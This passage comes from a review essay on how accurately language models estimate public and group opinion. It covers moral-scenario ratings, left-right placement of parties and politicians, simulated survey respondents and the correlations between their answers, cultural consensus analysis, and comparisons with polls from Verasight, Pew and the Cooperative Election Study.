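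The simulated Singaporeans in the study by Lam and colleagues were too accepting of divorce but too strict about wrongly claimed benefits. This may also reflect a mixture of trained standards, since an assistant trained to be tolerant and honest might well give both answers if asked for its own view.

A proper test would change a model's own view while keeping its knowledge of the public the same, and none of these studies did that. One way to change the view is extra training on politically slanted text, which was used to make LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models in Rozado's comparison. If two such models started from the same base and gave different estimates of what Americans think, the difference would have to come from the slanted training. That training could also change what the models know about the public, so the slanted text would have to contain no information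 about public opinion.

### Evidence from moral judgments

Psychologists have collected average human ratings for hundreds of short moral scenarios, so it is easy to compare models with people. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues gave 464 of them to GPT-3.5 and found a correlation of 0.95 between its ratings and the human averages. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this success depended on familiar wording. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios to alter the meaning substantially. They had 374 Americans and four models rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

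| Action | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free prisoners | wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting lethal traps | for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On the original wording, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The average human rating changed by 2.2 points, but GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.4. Even the rating from Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, changed by just 1.25.

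These mistakes look more like misreadings than criterion drift, since no moral standard makes shaving a man as bad as humiliating him. The scenarios were designed to cause errors, and the four models are old, so stronger ones would probably detect more of the changes. Still, accuracy on well-known questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones, such as how people would judge a new proposal from a government or company.

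Correlation is also the wrong measure for a group mean. A model that doubled every human rating would have a perfect correlation and be wrong almost everywhere. On the original scenarios, people gave an average of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things, and GPT-4o-mini gave 3.70. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a study by Grizzard and colleagues in which the correlation was almost perfect but the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios.

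Wu and Dreher's own experiment offers better evidence of a distinct moral standard. In the four versions of its scenario, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, 867 in all, rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Five models then gave the same ratings while playing people of matching age, gender and student status. Across the four versions, the models' average character ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.75 to 0.95, although four points are very few for a correlation.

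The models rated the doctors' motives differently from people. People in the smaller group thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points), and somewhat more eager to harm a colleague (+0.66). Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none raised its rating of eagerness to harm by as much as people did. The models' ratings were typically more than a point away from the human averages. People seem to have mixed feelings about whistleblowers, which the models' ratings mostly don't reflect. We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned that reporting fraud is right and rates the person accordingly. Wu and Dreher note that the training text, the prompt or a different use of the scale could also explain it.

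Newer models are not reliably closer to people in their moral priorities. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* measures how far each model's priorities are from those of human participants in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest, at a distance of 0.6. Most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

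In all of these studies, the models gave their own ratings or answered in the role of a person. No one asked them to estimate a group's average rating or percentage, which usually works better. The results show that models' moral standards differ from people's in consistent ways, but the models might report the human average more accurately if asked for it.

### Whether a correct average can replace participation

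Even if a model's estimates were always exactly right, it would still be an open question whether a decision-maker may use them instead of asking the people affected.

There is a good case, based on how polls work, that using a model's estimate instead of asking people is sometimes acceptable. A survey of 1,000 people already stands in for millions who were never called, and few people think this wrongs those millions. If a model gives the same figure, the decision-maker has the same information. The realistic alternative is often consulting no one. A small website that can't afford to recruit non-binary raters will probably rely on its own staff's sense of what is offensive, and an accurate estimate would at least give non-binary people's views some influence. Amin and colleagues add that cheap estimates would free human raters for the cases that most need them.

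Neuman and colleagues go further and suggest that people could learn from models' moral judgments. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, class or talents. A model has no race or class, so its judgments might be similarly impartial. But a model without an identity can still be skewed by its training text, which Neuman and colleagues themselves call unrepresentative. Their argument also applies only to the model's own judgments, not to its estimates of other people's. A model that gave its own judgment when asked what Texans think would be doing what Amin and colleagues warn about.

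The case against relying on these estimates starts with the fact that people who are consulted can object to the question, suggest a new option, or change their minds after hearing from others. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares models with America in One Room, a project in which voters gave their opinions after discussing policies together, and warns that the models' systematic biases could mislead policy decisions. Even an unbiased estimate of what people think today would leave out the discussion. An average also hides how much each person has at stake. If 70% of a town mildly favours a new road and the other 30% would lose their homes, the group mean is 0.7, but the decision should probably depend on much more than that number.

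Stray and colleagues hold that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust. People who lose a vote have some reason to accept the result because they took part, but an estimate made without them gives them no such reason. But Stray and colleagues also found that people who disagreed strongly about an issue often approved of the same balanced answer, and approval differed between the sides by less than 5 percentage points on average. So opponents might also accept the same estimate of public opinion, though nobody in that study had to live with a decision based on one.

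A practical objection to removing people entirely is that researchers must keep asking members of the group to know whether a model's estimates are right. Schröder and colleagues cite this argument against replacing participants in psychology, and add that researchers can take responsibility only for results they can check. This objection is strongest when models are used on new questions. Where questions are similar and numerous, as in content moderation, an occasional check may be enough.

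Amin and colleagues accept that direct participation may matter more than accuracy in high-stakes or normative matters. This seems right. As a rough rule, an estimate can reasonably help sort a million comments for review, because each decision is small and a person can appeal it, but it is a poor substitute for a hearing when a decision takes something important from a group. If a council relies on a correct estimate that 80% of disabled residents would accept the closure of a bus route, the other 20% get no chance to explain how they would reach the hospital.

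## Judgments on one scale and on several

Placing a politician on a left-right scale requires only one number. Models are good at producing it, and researchers can often check the result against expert ratings or voting records. Judgments with several dimensions are harder because the model also has to get the relationships between the answers right.

### Placing politicians and texts from left to right

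*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes the two main ways political scientists measured party positions before language models. In expert surveys, such as the Chapel Hill Expert Survey of European parties, specialists on each country rate its parties on a set scale. In the Manifesto Project, coders assign every statement in a party's manifesto to a category and turn the tallies into a position. Both methods are expensive, and each new document requires more paid work.

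The "asking and averaging" method of Le Mens and Gallego uses a model in place of the coders. The model reads one sentence or tweet at a time and returns a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the text has no political content. If the three political sentences in a short speech score 30, 45 and 60, the speech's position is the average of these scores, 45. Misjudgments of single sentences can cancel because the method averages scores for different pieces of text, not repeated answers about the same piece. Scoring a whole manifesto in one prompt gave less accurate positions.

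With the best models, these positions correlated above 0.90 with experts' coding of 18 British manifestos, crowd workers' coding of 36 European Parliament speeches, and the voting records of US senators. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more human raters. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the manifesto and speech tests with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Its correlations with the human coding were 0.98 for economic policy and 0.95 for social policy in the manifestos, and 0.95 for the speeches. GPT-4o had already reached 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93, so there was little left to improve.

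A model can also place politicians without reading anything they wrote. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave ChatGPT the names, parties and states of two US senators at a time and asked which was more conservative. They covered all 5,151 possible pairs and converted the answers into positions with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each senator i a position θ_i such that

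P(i is judged more conservative than j) = exp(θ_i) / [exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)]

The resulting scale had a correlation of 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used scale based on how senators vote. Within the parties, the correlation was 0.84 for Democrats and only 0.65 for Republicans. The overall figure makes the scale look better than it is, because the prompt supplied each senator's party, which already accounts for most of the differences between senators. Suppose a senate is split equally between the parties, Democrats average 40 points left of centre and Republicans 40 points right, and senators typically stand 10 points from their party's average. A measure that recorded only party would then have a correlation of 0.97 with the true positions.

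Language models' ratings of politicians differ from scores based on voting records partly because the two measure different things. ChatGPT placed Bernie Sanders at the liberal end, as party activists do, but DW-NOMINATE puts him closer to the centre because he sometimes votes against the Democrats. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) concludes that asking a model about named politicians comes closer to measuring how the politicians are perceived than how they behave.

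### Why placement is easier, and where it fails

Journalists and academics often describe politicians as left or right, so the training text contains many direct statements of where politicians stand. People who place texts on this scale also tend to agree. Two random halves of the expert ratings in Le Mens and Gallego's benchmark for British manifestos give positions that correlate at 0.99. Because the raters agree so closely, it hardly matters whose judgments a model gives too much weight. Correlation is also a more lenient test, because a model that put every party exactly 10 points too far left would still correlate perfectly with the experts' placements.

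Placement is less accurate when the model is given only a name and the politicians are less famous than US senators. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models compare European parties by name for eight election years between 1984 and 2019. The average correlation with expert placements was 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Even these correlations may overstate the models' accuracy, because the expert placements were public before the models were trained and the models may partly have recalled them.

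Many parties outside the West have no expert placements for a model to recall or for researchers to check its answers against. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models place 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on up to sixteen scales. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but Gara points out that they may share mistakes. In a small trial, placements changed more when the same model scored parties again from cited documents than when a different model scored them. Some of the disagreement between models came from ambiguous wording rather than inaccuracy. When scoring a party's attitude to the existing regime after a revolution, models differed over whether "the regime" meant the one the party had toppled or the one it now defended.

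A model can also place something correctly from left to right but let that position distort another judgment. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had three models rate 2,302 news outlets from the text of their homepages. The models' left–right labels agreed strongly with those of two services that employ people to rate outlets, but the models made errors in judging reliability. Among outlets that NewsGuard, one of the two services, considers reliable, all three models labelled right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Right-leaning keywords appeared almost exclusively in the models' descriptions of unreliable outlets, so the models may have learned to treat conservative politics as a sign of poor journalism. NewsGuard also considers things that a homepage may not show, such as how an outlet corrects mistakes. This could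 explain why the models made errors, but it less easily explains why the errors fell mostly on right-leaning outlets.

### Two correct shares and a wrong combination

Averaging several issues into one position can hide large differences between them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures models' own positions, found that Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. On a single dimension, most models looked moderate compared with US legislators. When the researchers added a second dimension for civil rights and social justice, the models were more liberal on it than most Democrats in Congress.

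One remedy for politicians is to use a separate scale for each issue. On Wu and colleagues' scale of support for gun control, Sanders falls in the middle of the Democrats. On their abortion scale, the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski fall among the Democrats. For a whole population, though, accurate results on each issue aren't enough, because they don't show which combinations of opinions people hold.

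Suppose half of a country supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter border controls, and a model estimates both shares correctly.

| | True share | Model's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports both | 25% | 45% |
| Supports only the carbon tax | 25% | 5% |
| Supports only border controls | 25% | 5% |
| Supports neither | 25% | 45% |

Each policy has 50% support in both columns, but the model estimates that 45% of voters support the two together, when only 25% do. A party relying on the model would therefore overestimate support for a programme that included both. The country would also look far more divided than it is, because 90% of the simulated people support both policies or neither, compared with 50% of the real people.

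If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support each policy and r is the correlation between the two opinions, then

P(both) = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

When both shares are 50%, joint support is 0.25 + 0.25r, where r is the correlation. In the example, the true correlation is 0 and the model's is 0.8. The two shares alone are compatible with any level of joint support from 0% to 50%.

A user could ask the model what share of a group supports both of two policies. But ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so researchers who want to know how all the answers combine usually simulate individual respondents and see which answers occur together.

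### Whether simulated publics link opinions as people do

Bang and colleagues, whose study of latent predispositions found simulated Democrats and Republicans too far apart, also compared how opinions correlated in the simulated and human data. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated public, and a respondent's party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Political scientists have held since the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged follow a consistent ideology, but almost all of the simulated people followed one.

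These multiples produce proportionally smaller errors in a joint share, the percentage of people who hold both of two views. If two policies each have 50% support and the true correlation is 0.1, then 27.5% of people support both. Multiplying the correlation by 1.6 to 4.6 raises this to between 29% and 36.5%, an error of 1.5 to 9 points. The highest multiple came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered all the questions for a person at once, while the other two models answered them one by one. Answering them together may have made its answers more alike.

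The usual remedies for exaggerated correlations are to make the model's choices more random, tell it that real people hold mixed views, or give each simulated person a life story. All three can weaken the correlations, but mainly by adding noise. A survey question's reliability is the correlation between the answers the same people give to it on two occasions. If two questions both have reliability ρ, noise reduces the correlation between them from r to ρr. With a reliability of 0.5, an exaggerated correlation of 0.4 falls to a realistic 0.2, even though the underlying opinions are still too closely linked. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8% of the time. Simulated people with these remedies, run on Qwen3.8-27B, switched 15% to 18% of the time, so a survey that followed them over time would show changes of opinion that never happened.

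Bang and colleagues propose giving each simulated person lasting individual traits instead. The prompt includes how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and where they depart from their party, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate than others who share their politics. They draw these traits at random, with more departures for people who pay less attention to politics. They then make the answers steadier and adjust them to match real poll results within each party. When they held steadiness at 90% of the human level, this method had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. In one combination, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people.

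The method did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. When both approaches used party-level poll results, its error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for simply telling the model that people hold mixed views. Because the method takes the share who support each policy from polls and uses the model only to estimate the links between opinions, it can add detail to an existing poll but can't replace one.

Other research also finds that simulated people are too consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with twenty sources of human data. When a personality questionnaire repeated a statement word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, up to 99% for Google's Gemma. When a question changed its wording but not its meaning, people's answers matched about 85% of the time, while eight of the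 models gave matching answers every time.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time but gave contradictory answers to pairs of opposite personality statements in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for people. In a US Census Bureau survey, people's answers to questions about the same characteristic correlated more strongly than their answers about different ones, by about 0.20. For the four models with usable results, this gap was between −0.09 and 0.07, so they barely distinguished one characteristic from another. The paper discloses that the researchers work for a company that develops simulated audiences, which if anything makes these unflattering results more credible.

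Whether a simulation needs more or less randomness depends on the model. Bang and colleagues found too much noise in Qwen's answers, but the simulated people they ran on a Gemma model mostly changed their answers less often than real people. Both results fit the benchmark, in which models were too consistent, with two exceptions. One of these was Qwen3.8-27B, which repeated its answer only 54% of the time.

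A statistical formula can reproduce the patterns in survey answers as well as the best language models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-question survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. They scored how well each model reproduced the structure of the human answers, including the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a formula that imitates the spread of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 using data from other employees. The real answers of the same people scored 0.89. The copula needs human answers to the same questions, so it can't be used on a new topic. Where such answers exist, this result gives little reason to prefer a language model.

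Matching human answers more closely on single questions doesn't guarantee a better match on the correlations between questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 World Values Survey questions like ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Extra training on posts from online forums for each group brought the share of each answer closer to the human share than telling the model which group to represent. But the simple instruction reproduced the correlations slightly better, and neither method came close to the human pattern. Williams and colleagues correlated the average answers of the ten groups, not the answers of individuals, and correlations across only ten overlapping groups are unstable.

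Models may contain better information about the links between attitudes than the answers of their simulated respondents show. Bang and colleagues cite work by Ma and Powell in which models predicted fairly well how pairs of attitudes go together. Asking a model for the correlation directly may therefore work better than simulating people and computing it, just as asking for a percentage usually works better than counting simulated answers.

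### Musical taste as a further test

Amin and colleagues also warned that their toxicity result might not hold for aesthetic preferences. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on these preferences using a 2012 survey in which 9,249 Americans said which of 17 kinds of music they liked. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer repeatedly in the role of each participant.

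The simulated participants liked 40% to 46% of the genres on average, while the real participants liked 24%. Only 19% of real participants liked folk music, compared with 82% in GPT-4.1's simulation. Ma and colleagues found little evidence that scarce training text about some groups caused this. The models reproduced the tastes of White, richer and better-educated people slightly less accurately than those of others, although they also did worse for women than for men.

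On average, the simulated links between tastes were about as strong as the real ones, but the models linked the wrong genres. Ma and colleagues measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The average over all 136 pairs of genres was 0.25 in the simulated data and 0.26 in the survey, but the correlation between the simulated and real associations was only 0.06. The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 in the survey and 0.04 in the simulation, while the one between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 in the survey and 0.61 in the simulation. Cramér's V does not record direction, so the 0.61 may mean that simulated hip-hop fans disliked bluegrass, which would fit a stereotype.

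Some of this comes from the inflated shares. In GPT-4.1's answers, 96% liked classic rock and 74% liked blues. With shares that high, V could not exceed 0.34 even if every blues fan liked classic rock, while the human value was 0.40. The inflated shares do not explain the excess associations, which probably come from stereotypes. Women in the survey were about 11 points more likely than men of similar background to like Broadway musicals, and the models added another 45 points to this gap. In the models' answers, liking classical music and jazz also depended heavily on income, which hardly mattered among the real participants.

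The study used 2025 models to simulate individual people, and newer models asked for percentages might do better. Still, it shows that a realistic average correlation is weak evidence that a model has the structure right.

### Checking whether a group shares an answer

An average can misdescribe a group whose members don't share a common view. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests for a common view before computing the group's answer. It starts from many people's answers to a set of questions on one topic. The researcher correlates each person's answers with every other person's, which produces a table called the agreement matrix, and then finds the single pattern of answers that accounts for the most agreement. The matrix's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how much each independent pattern accounts for, so the strength of the main one is

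λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

If everyone follows the same pattern, this ratio is 1. If half of the group follows one pattern and half follows an unrelated one, it is 0.5. Each person also gets a "competence" score, which measures how closely they follow the main pattern, not whether they are right. The consensus answer to a question is the average answer, giving more weight to people with higher scores.

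*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on twelve topics. Ten models answered the same questions for each country under six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers to compare with the human ones. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and the second is for five with more, such as Malaysia.

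| Topic | Questions with the same consensus answer | Strength of main pattern, models minus people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 80%, 100% | +0.18, +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88%, 80% | +0.12, +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48%, 36% | +0.15, +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36%, 44% | −0.31, −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but agreed with each other more than people's answers did. On science and technology, they also agreed with each other more than people's did, but mostly differed from the human consensus. On happiness, they usually differed from the human consensus, and for the less diverse countries they agreed with each other much less than people's did.

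Pothugunta and Lalor interpret the extra agreement as models erasing human diversity, but the study's design makes some of that agreement inevitable. The 60 sets of answers come from models told to answer for a country, not from 60 simulated citizens. Ten accurate estimates of the typical Malaysian answer should be similar even if Malaysians disagree with each other. The mismatched answers on science and happiness are stronger evidence of error.

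Pothugunta and Lalor's version of the method also misses an even split between opposing camps, which matters for politics. If two equal camps give exactly opposite answers, a single pattern accounts for all the answers, because one camp follows it and the other reverses it, so the ratio is 1. They ignore the sign when they compute competence, so everyone gets the same high score, and the "consensus" is a midpoint that neither camp holds. Keeping the sign would reveal the split, because one camp's scores would be negative.

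A researcher could run this check on a small human survey before relying on a model's estimate. Two strong patterns, or a group of people with negative scores, would be a sign that the group mean depends on the relative sizes of the camps, which a model may misjudge. The researcher can't get this warning from the models' answers, because on science and technology those answers agreed with each other where people's did not.

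## Political opinion compared with polls and elections

Politics offers more ways to check a model's estimates than most subjects do. Pollsters publish the views of many groups on hundreds of policies, and election results don't depend on a sample. In one test, a model came within 3 percentage points of a human poll on how many Americans approved of President Donald Trump, but overestimated support for a little-known zoning proposal by 31 points.

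### Policy questions and ideological groups

Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's estimates with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, which is large enough to measure opinion in fairly narrow groups. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels from very liberal to very conservative), gender (men and women) and race (white and non-white). The 84 questions covered subjects from health care and federal spending to the war in Ukraine, and each had two, four or five possible answers. The researchers left out questions about respondents' own political leanings because the group labels would have revealed the answers.

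To compare average opinions, *Estimating Group Opinion on Politics and Cultural Values with Language Models* places the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution question came closer to the human average than synthetic respondents did in 1,222 of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, or 73%. Its average error was 14.7 points, which was 10.4 points smaller than that of synthetic respondents. If 60% of a group supports a policy, an error of that size means an estimate of about 45% or 75%.

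The figure of 14.7 points may be too high. Gong and colleagues also computed the earth mover's distance, which is how far the estimated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones. It averaged 9 points. Moving answers by an average of 9 points can't change their mean by more than 9 points, so the two figures can't both be on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers may not have rescaled the averages for questions with four or five answers, in which case the true average miss is at most 9 points. Distribution questions did better either way, because they also led by 10.7 points on the earth mover's distance.

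The two methods differed most in how much variety of opinion they produced. The standard deviation of the synthetic respondents' answers was 0.42 too low on average, while that of the distribution question was 0.04 too high. The second average understates the distribution question's errors, which ranged from 0.42 too low to 0.59 too high for individual combinations and offset each other when averaged.

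GPT-4o-mini's errors were largest for conservatives. After allowing for differences between questions, its error in estimating average opinion was 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, and 4.6 points larger for conservative groups. It was only 1.3 points larger for very liberal groups and 0.8 points larger for liberal groups. Race and gender made almost no difference. When measured by earth mover's distance, the extra error for both conservative categories was only about 1.5 points, so the size of this gap depends on the measure.

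Gong and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction. The model may have estimated conservatives to be more moderate than they are, which could happen if its own left-leaning answers affected its estimates. It may also have estimated them to be more uniformly conservative than they are. Both errors would produce the same score but lead a campaign relying on the estimates to opposite conclusions.

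Gong and colleagues infer that the model did better than average on two divisive subjects, abortion and attitudes to race and gender. The inference is indirect, because they represented each question's meaning by 100 numbers and looked at which numbers were associated with small errors. But there is good reason to expect this result. The prompt stated the group's ideology, and much of the disagreement about abortion in the United States is between ideological groups. Very liberal women mostly agree about abortion, so misweighting distorts an estimate for them much less than it distorts one for all women.

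Asking the model to justify its estimate in one sentence changed little, reducing the earth mover's distance by 0.3 points but increasing the error in average opinion by 0.7. Telling the model that the distribution need not be symmetric or include every answer also made the estimated average slightly less accurate. A single sentence from a small model is a weak test of reasoning, though, since newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer.

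### Forecasting which estimates will be wrong

Gong and colleagues built a statistical formula to predict the model's error from the group, the prompt and the meaning of the question, so that users could pay for human interviews only where the model's estimates are likely to be wrong. The formula allowed a topic to be harder to estimate for some groups than for others. The researchers tested it on questions they had not used to build it.

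For distribution questions, R², the share of the variation in the errors that the formula explains, was 0.53 for the whole distribution of answers and 0.69 for the spread, but only 0.27 for average opinion. For synthetic respondents, R² was below zero, so assuming the same error for every question would have worked better. Another advantage of distribution questions is therefore that a user has some idea of when they are likely to fail.

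The practical gain is modest. If errors have a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty that remains after the prediction is roughly

s × √(1 − R²)

The formula reduces the uncertainty from 6.8 points to about 4.7 for the whole distribution, and from 14 points to about 12 for average opinion. It predicts the size of an error but not its direction, so a user can't use it to correct the estimate. It also requires human answers to many similar questions, which a researcher exploring a new subject won't have.

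### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A model can do well on an old survey by reproducing results from its training text. GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023, and the survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023. They consider it unlikely that the text contained results for such specific groups, but they could not rule it out.

Tests on past elections have the same problem. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, cites a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which a model's simulated voters reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9. Those results had been public for almost four years. Most states also vote much as they did four years earlier, so the 2016 results would also have correlated highly with those of 2020.

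Morris ran his own test for Verasight. The company sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic surveys fail, which is a reason to read its conclusions with care. But Morris published the prompt and many of the resulting percentages, so others can repeat the test.

In June 2025, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults. Morris gave several OpenAI models a description of each person, including age, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and asked for the answer that person would most likely give. The models' average error in estimating the percentage who chose each answer ranged from 4 to 23 points. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated that 39% of Americans approved of Trump's performance as president and 60% disapproved, compared with 42% and 55% in the survey.

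Morris also asked about a proposal to limit cities' power to restrict the building of townhouses and apartments. Its supporters presented it as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a programme some Democrats had recently begun to promote, which called for building more housing and infrastructure.

| Answer | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
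| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The model put the wrong side ahead. Part of the error arises because some real people had no opinion, while simulated answers are almost never "don't know". But even among people with an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit the zoning rules, 20 points below the model's figure.

The question about Trump was also partly new, because his second term began in January 2025, after the model's training text ended. That text could not have included polls about the second term, but it did cover how Republicans and Democrats had judged him during his first, and the prompt stated each person's party. Americans had no such settled party positions on the zoning proposal. Whether party predicts the answer therefore seems to matter more than the question's date. Morris likewise found that simulated respondents did worse on questions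 that don't match party lines.

Later tests by the company fit this explanation. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the newer GPT-5 was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration and did worse on novel questions. Having it reason before answering did not reliably help. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight built the strongest system it could. The system came within about 2 points of the human result on Trump's approval rating and on which party people wanted to control Congress, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer questions.

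In December 2025, Morris and Leff invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* This reduced the risk that a company testing synthetic respondents would choose questions that such respondents answer badly. Verasight asked the questions of 2,000 adults and a matching synthetic sample. Morris and Leff conclude that the synthetic sample failed to reproduce the human answers on both political and non-political subjects.

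Other research has also found that models can be inaccurate on new questions, even after training on survey data. Morris cites work by Kim and Lee in which only about 12% of such a model's estimates fell within 3 points of the survey result when the survey had not asked the question before.

None of these comparisons fully separates memory from inference. When pollsters have asked about a subject for years, the model may remember published figures, but the parties have also had time to take clear positions from which it could infer the answers. To separate the two, a researcher would need questions on which opinion closely follows party lines but which no pollster has asked, as well as decades-old poll questions that don't divide the parties.

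### Party lines and other stereotypes

When answers to a question divide along party lines, a model can predict the national result well from rough estimates of each party's answers. In the following invented example, the public consists of two parties of equal size.

| Support for a policy | Party A | Party B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan policy, real opinion | 90% | 10% | 50% |
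| Partisan policy, model exaggerates the gap | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Partisan policy, model understates the gap | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| Non-partisan policy, real opinion | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Non-partisan policy, model assumes party lines | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The model's national estimate for the partisan policy is exactly right because its errors about the parties cancel out. On the non-partisan policy, it predicts a difference between the parties that doesn't exist and misses the national figure by 15 points. Errors also cancel out in the strong system that Verasight built. It was only about 2 points off on the two familiar national questions, but Verasight reports errors of 10 to 14 points within party groups. A party that used such a system to find out what its own supporters think would get much less accurate answers than the national estimates.

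The Pew Research Center's study of September 2026 also found large errors for particular groups. Pew gave models profiles of survey respondents, had these "digital twins" answer in the respondents' place, and compared the results with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues conclude that synthetic surveys of this kind estimate the public mood poorly and are especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The result for Republicans agrees with what Gong and colleagues found for conservatives using a different method, so it is unlikely to come only from how either study asked the question.

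The synthetic respondents in Pew's study also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, Smith and colleagues write in a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Like Verasight, Pew surveys people, and it considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion. But it is a non-profit research organisation and doesn't compete with the sellers of synthetic respondents for customers.

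In Morris's data, the simulation exaggerated Black adults' disapproval of Trump, putting it at 85% when the survey found 70%. If about 180 of the 1,500 respondents were Black, roughly their share of the population, the survey figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. The prompt stated each person's party and ideology, which should have kept the model's estimate from going too far. Its estimates seem to place Black Americans of a given party and ideology further left than they are. This fits the finding of Shor and colleagues that models do worse on Black Republicans and other less common kinds of Americans.

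Such an error in a group this small shifts the national figure by less than 2 points, and errors in other groups can cancel it. In the same data, the simulation overestimated disapproval by 8 points among young people and underestimated it by 20 points among people who were not white, Black or Hispanic. The average error across all the groups Morris examined was 8 points, twice the error for the whole public.

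Some tests find exaggerated differences between groups, but Verasight's strong system made groups look more alike than they are by moving them too close to an even split. Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers question the model. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If it has to give the most likely answer for each person and is given only their group, it will answer that everyone in the first group supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the researcher instead records the probability that each person supports it, the gap stays at 20, or shrinks if the model gives cautious probabilities such as 55% and 45%.

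Morris asked for the most likely answer and found exaggerated differences for Black adults. Verasight recorded probabilities in its test on the 2026 Senate elections and found that the simulated differences between groups were too small. The difference in method could plausibly explain these two results, but nobody has yet confirmed this by using both methods on the same people and questions. The cause matters to users because a prompt is much easier to change than a stereotype in the model's training text is to remove.

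### Fourteen Senate races

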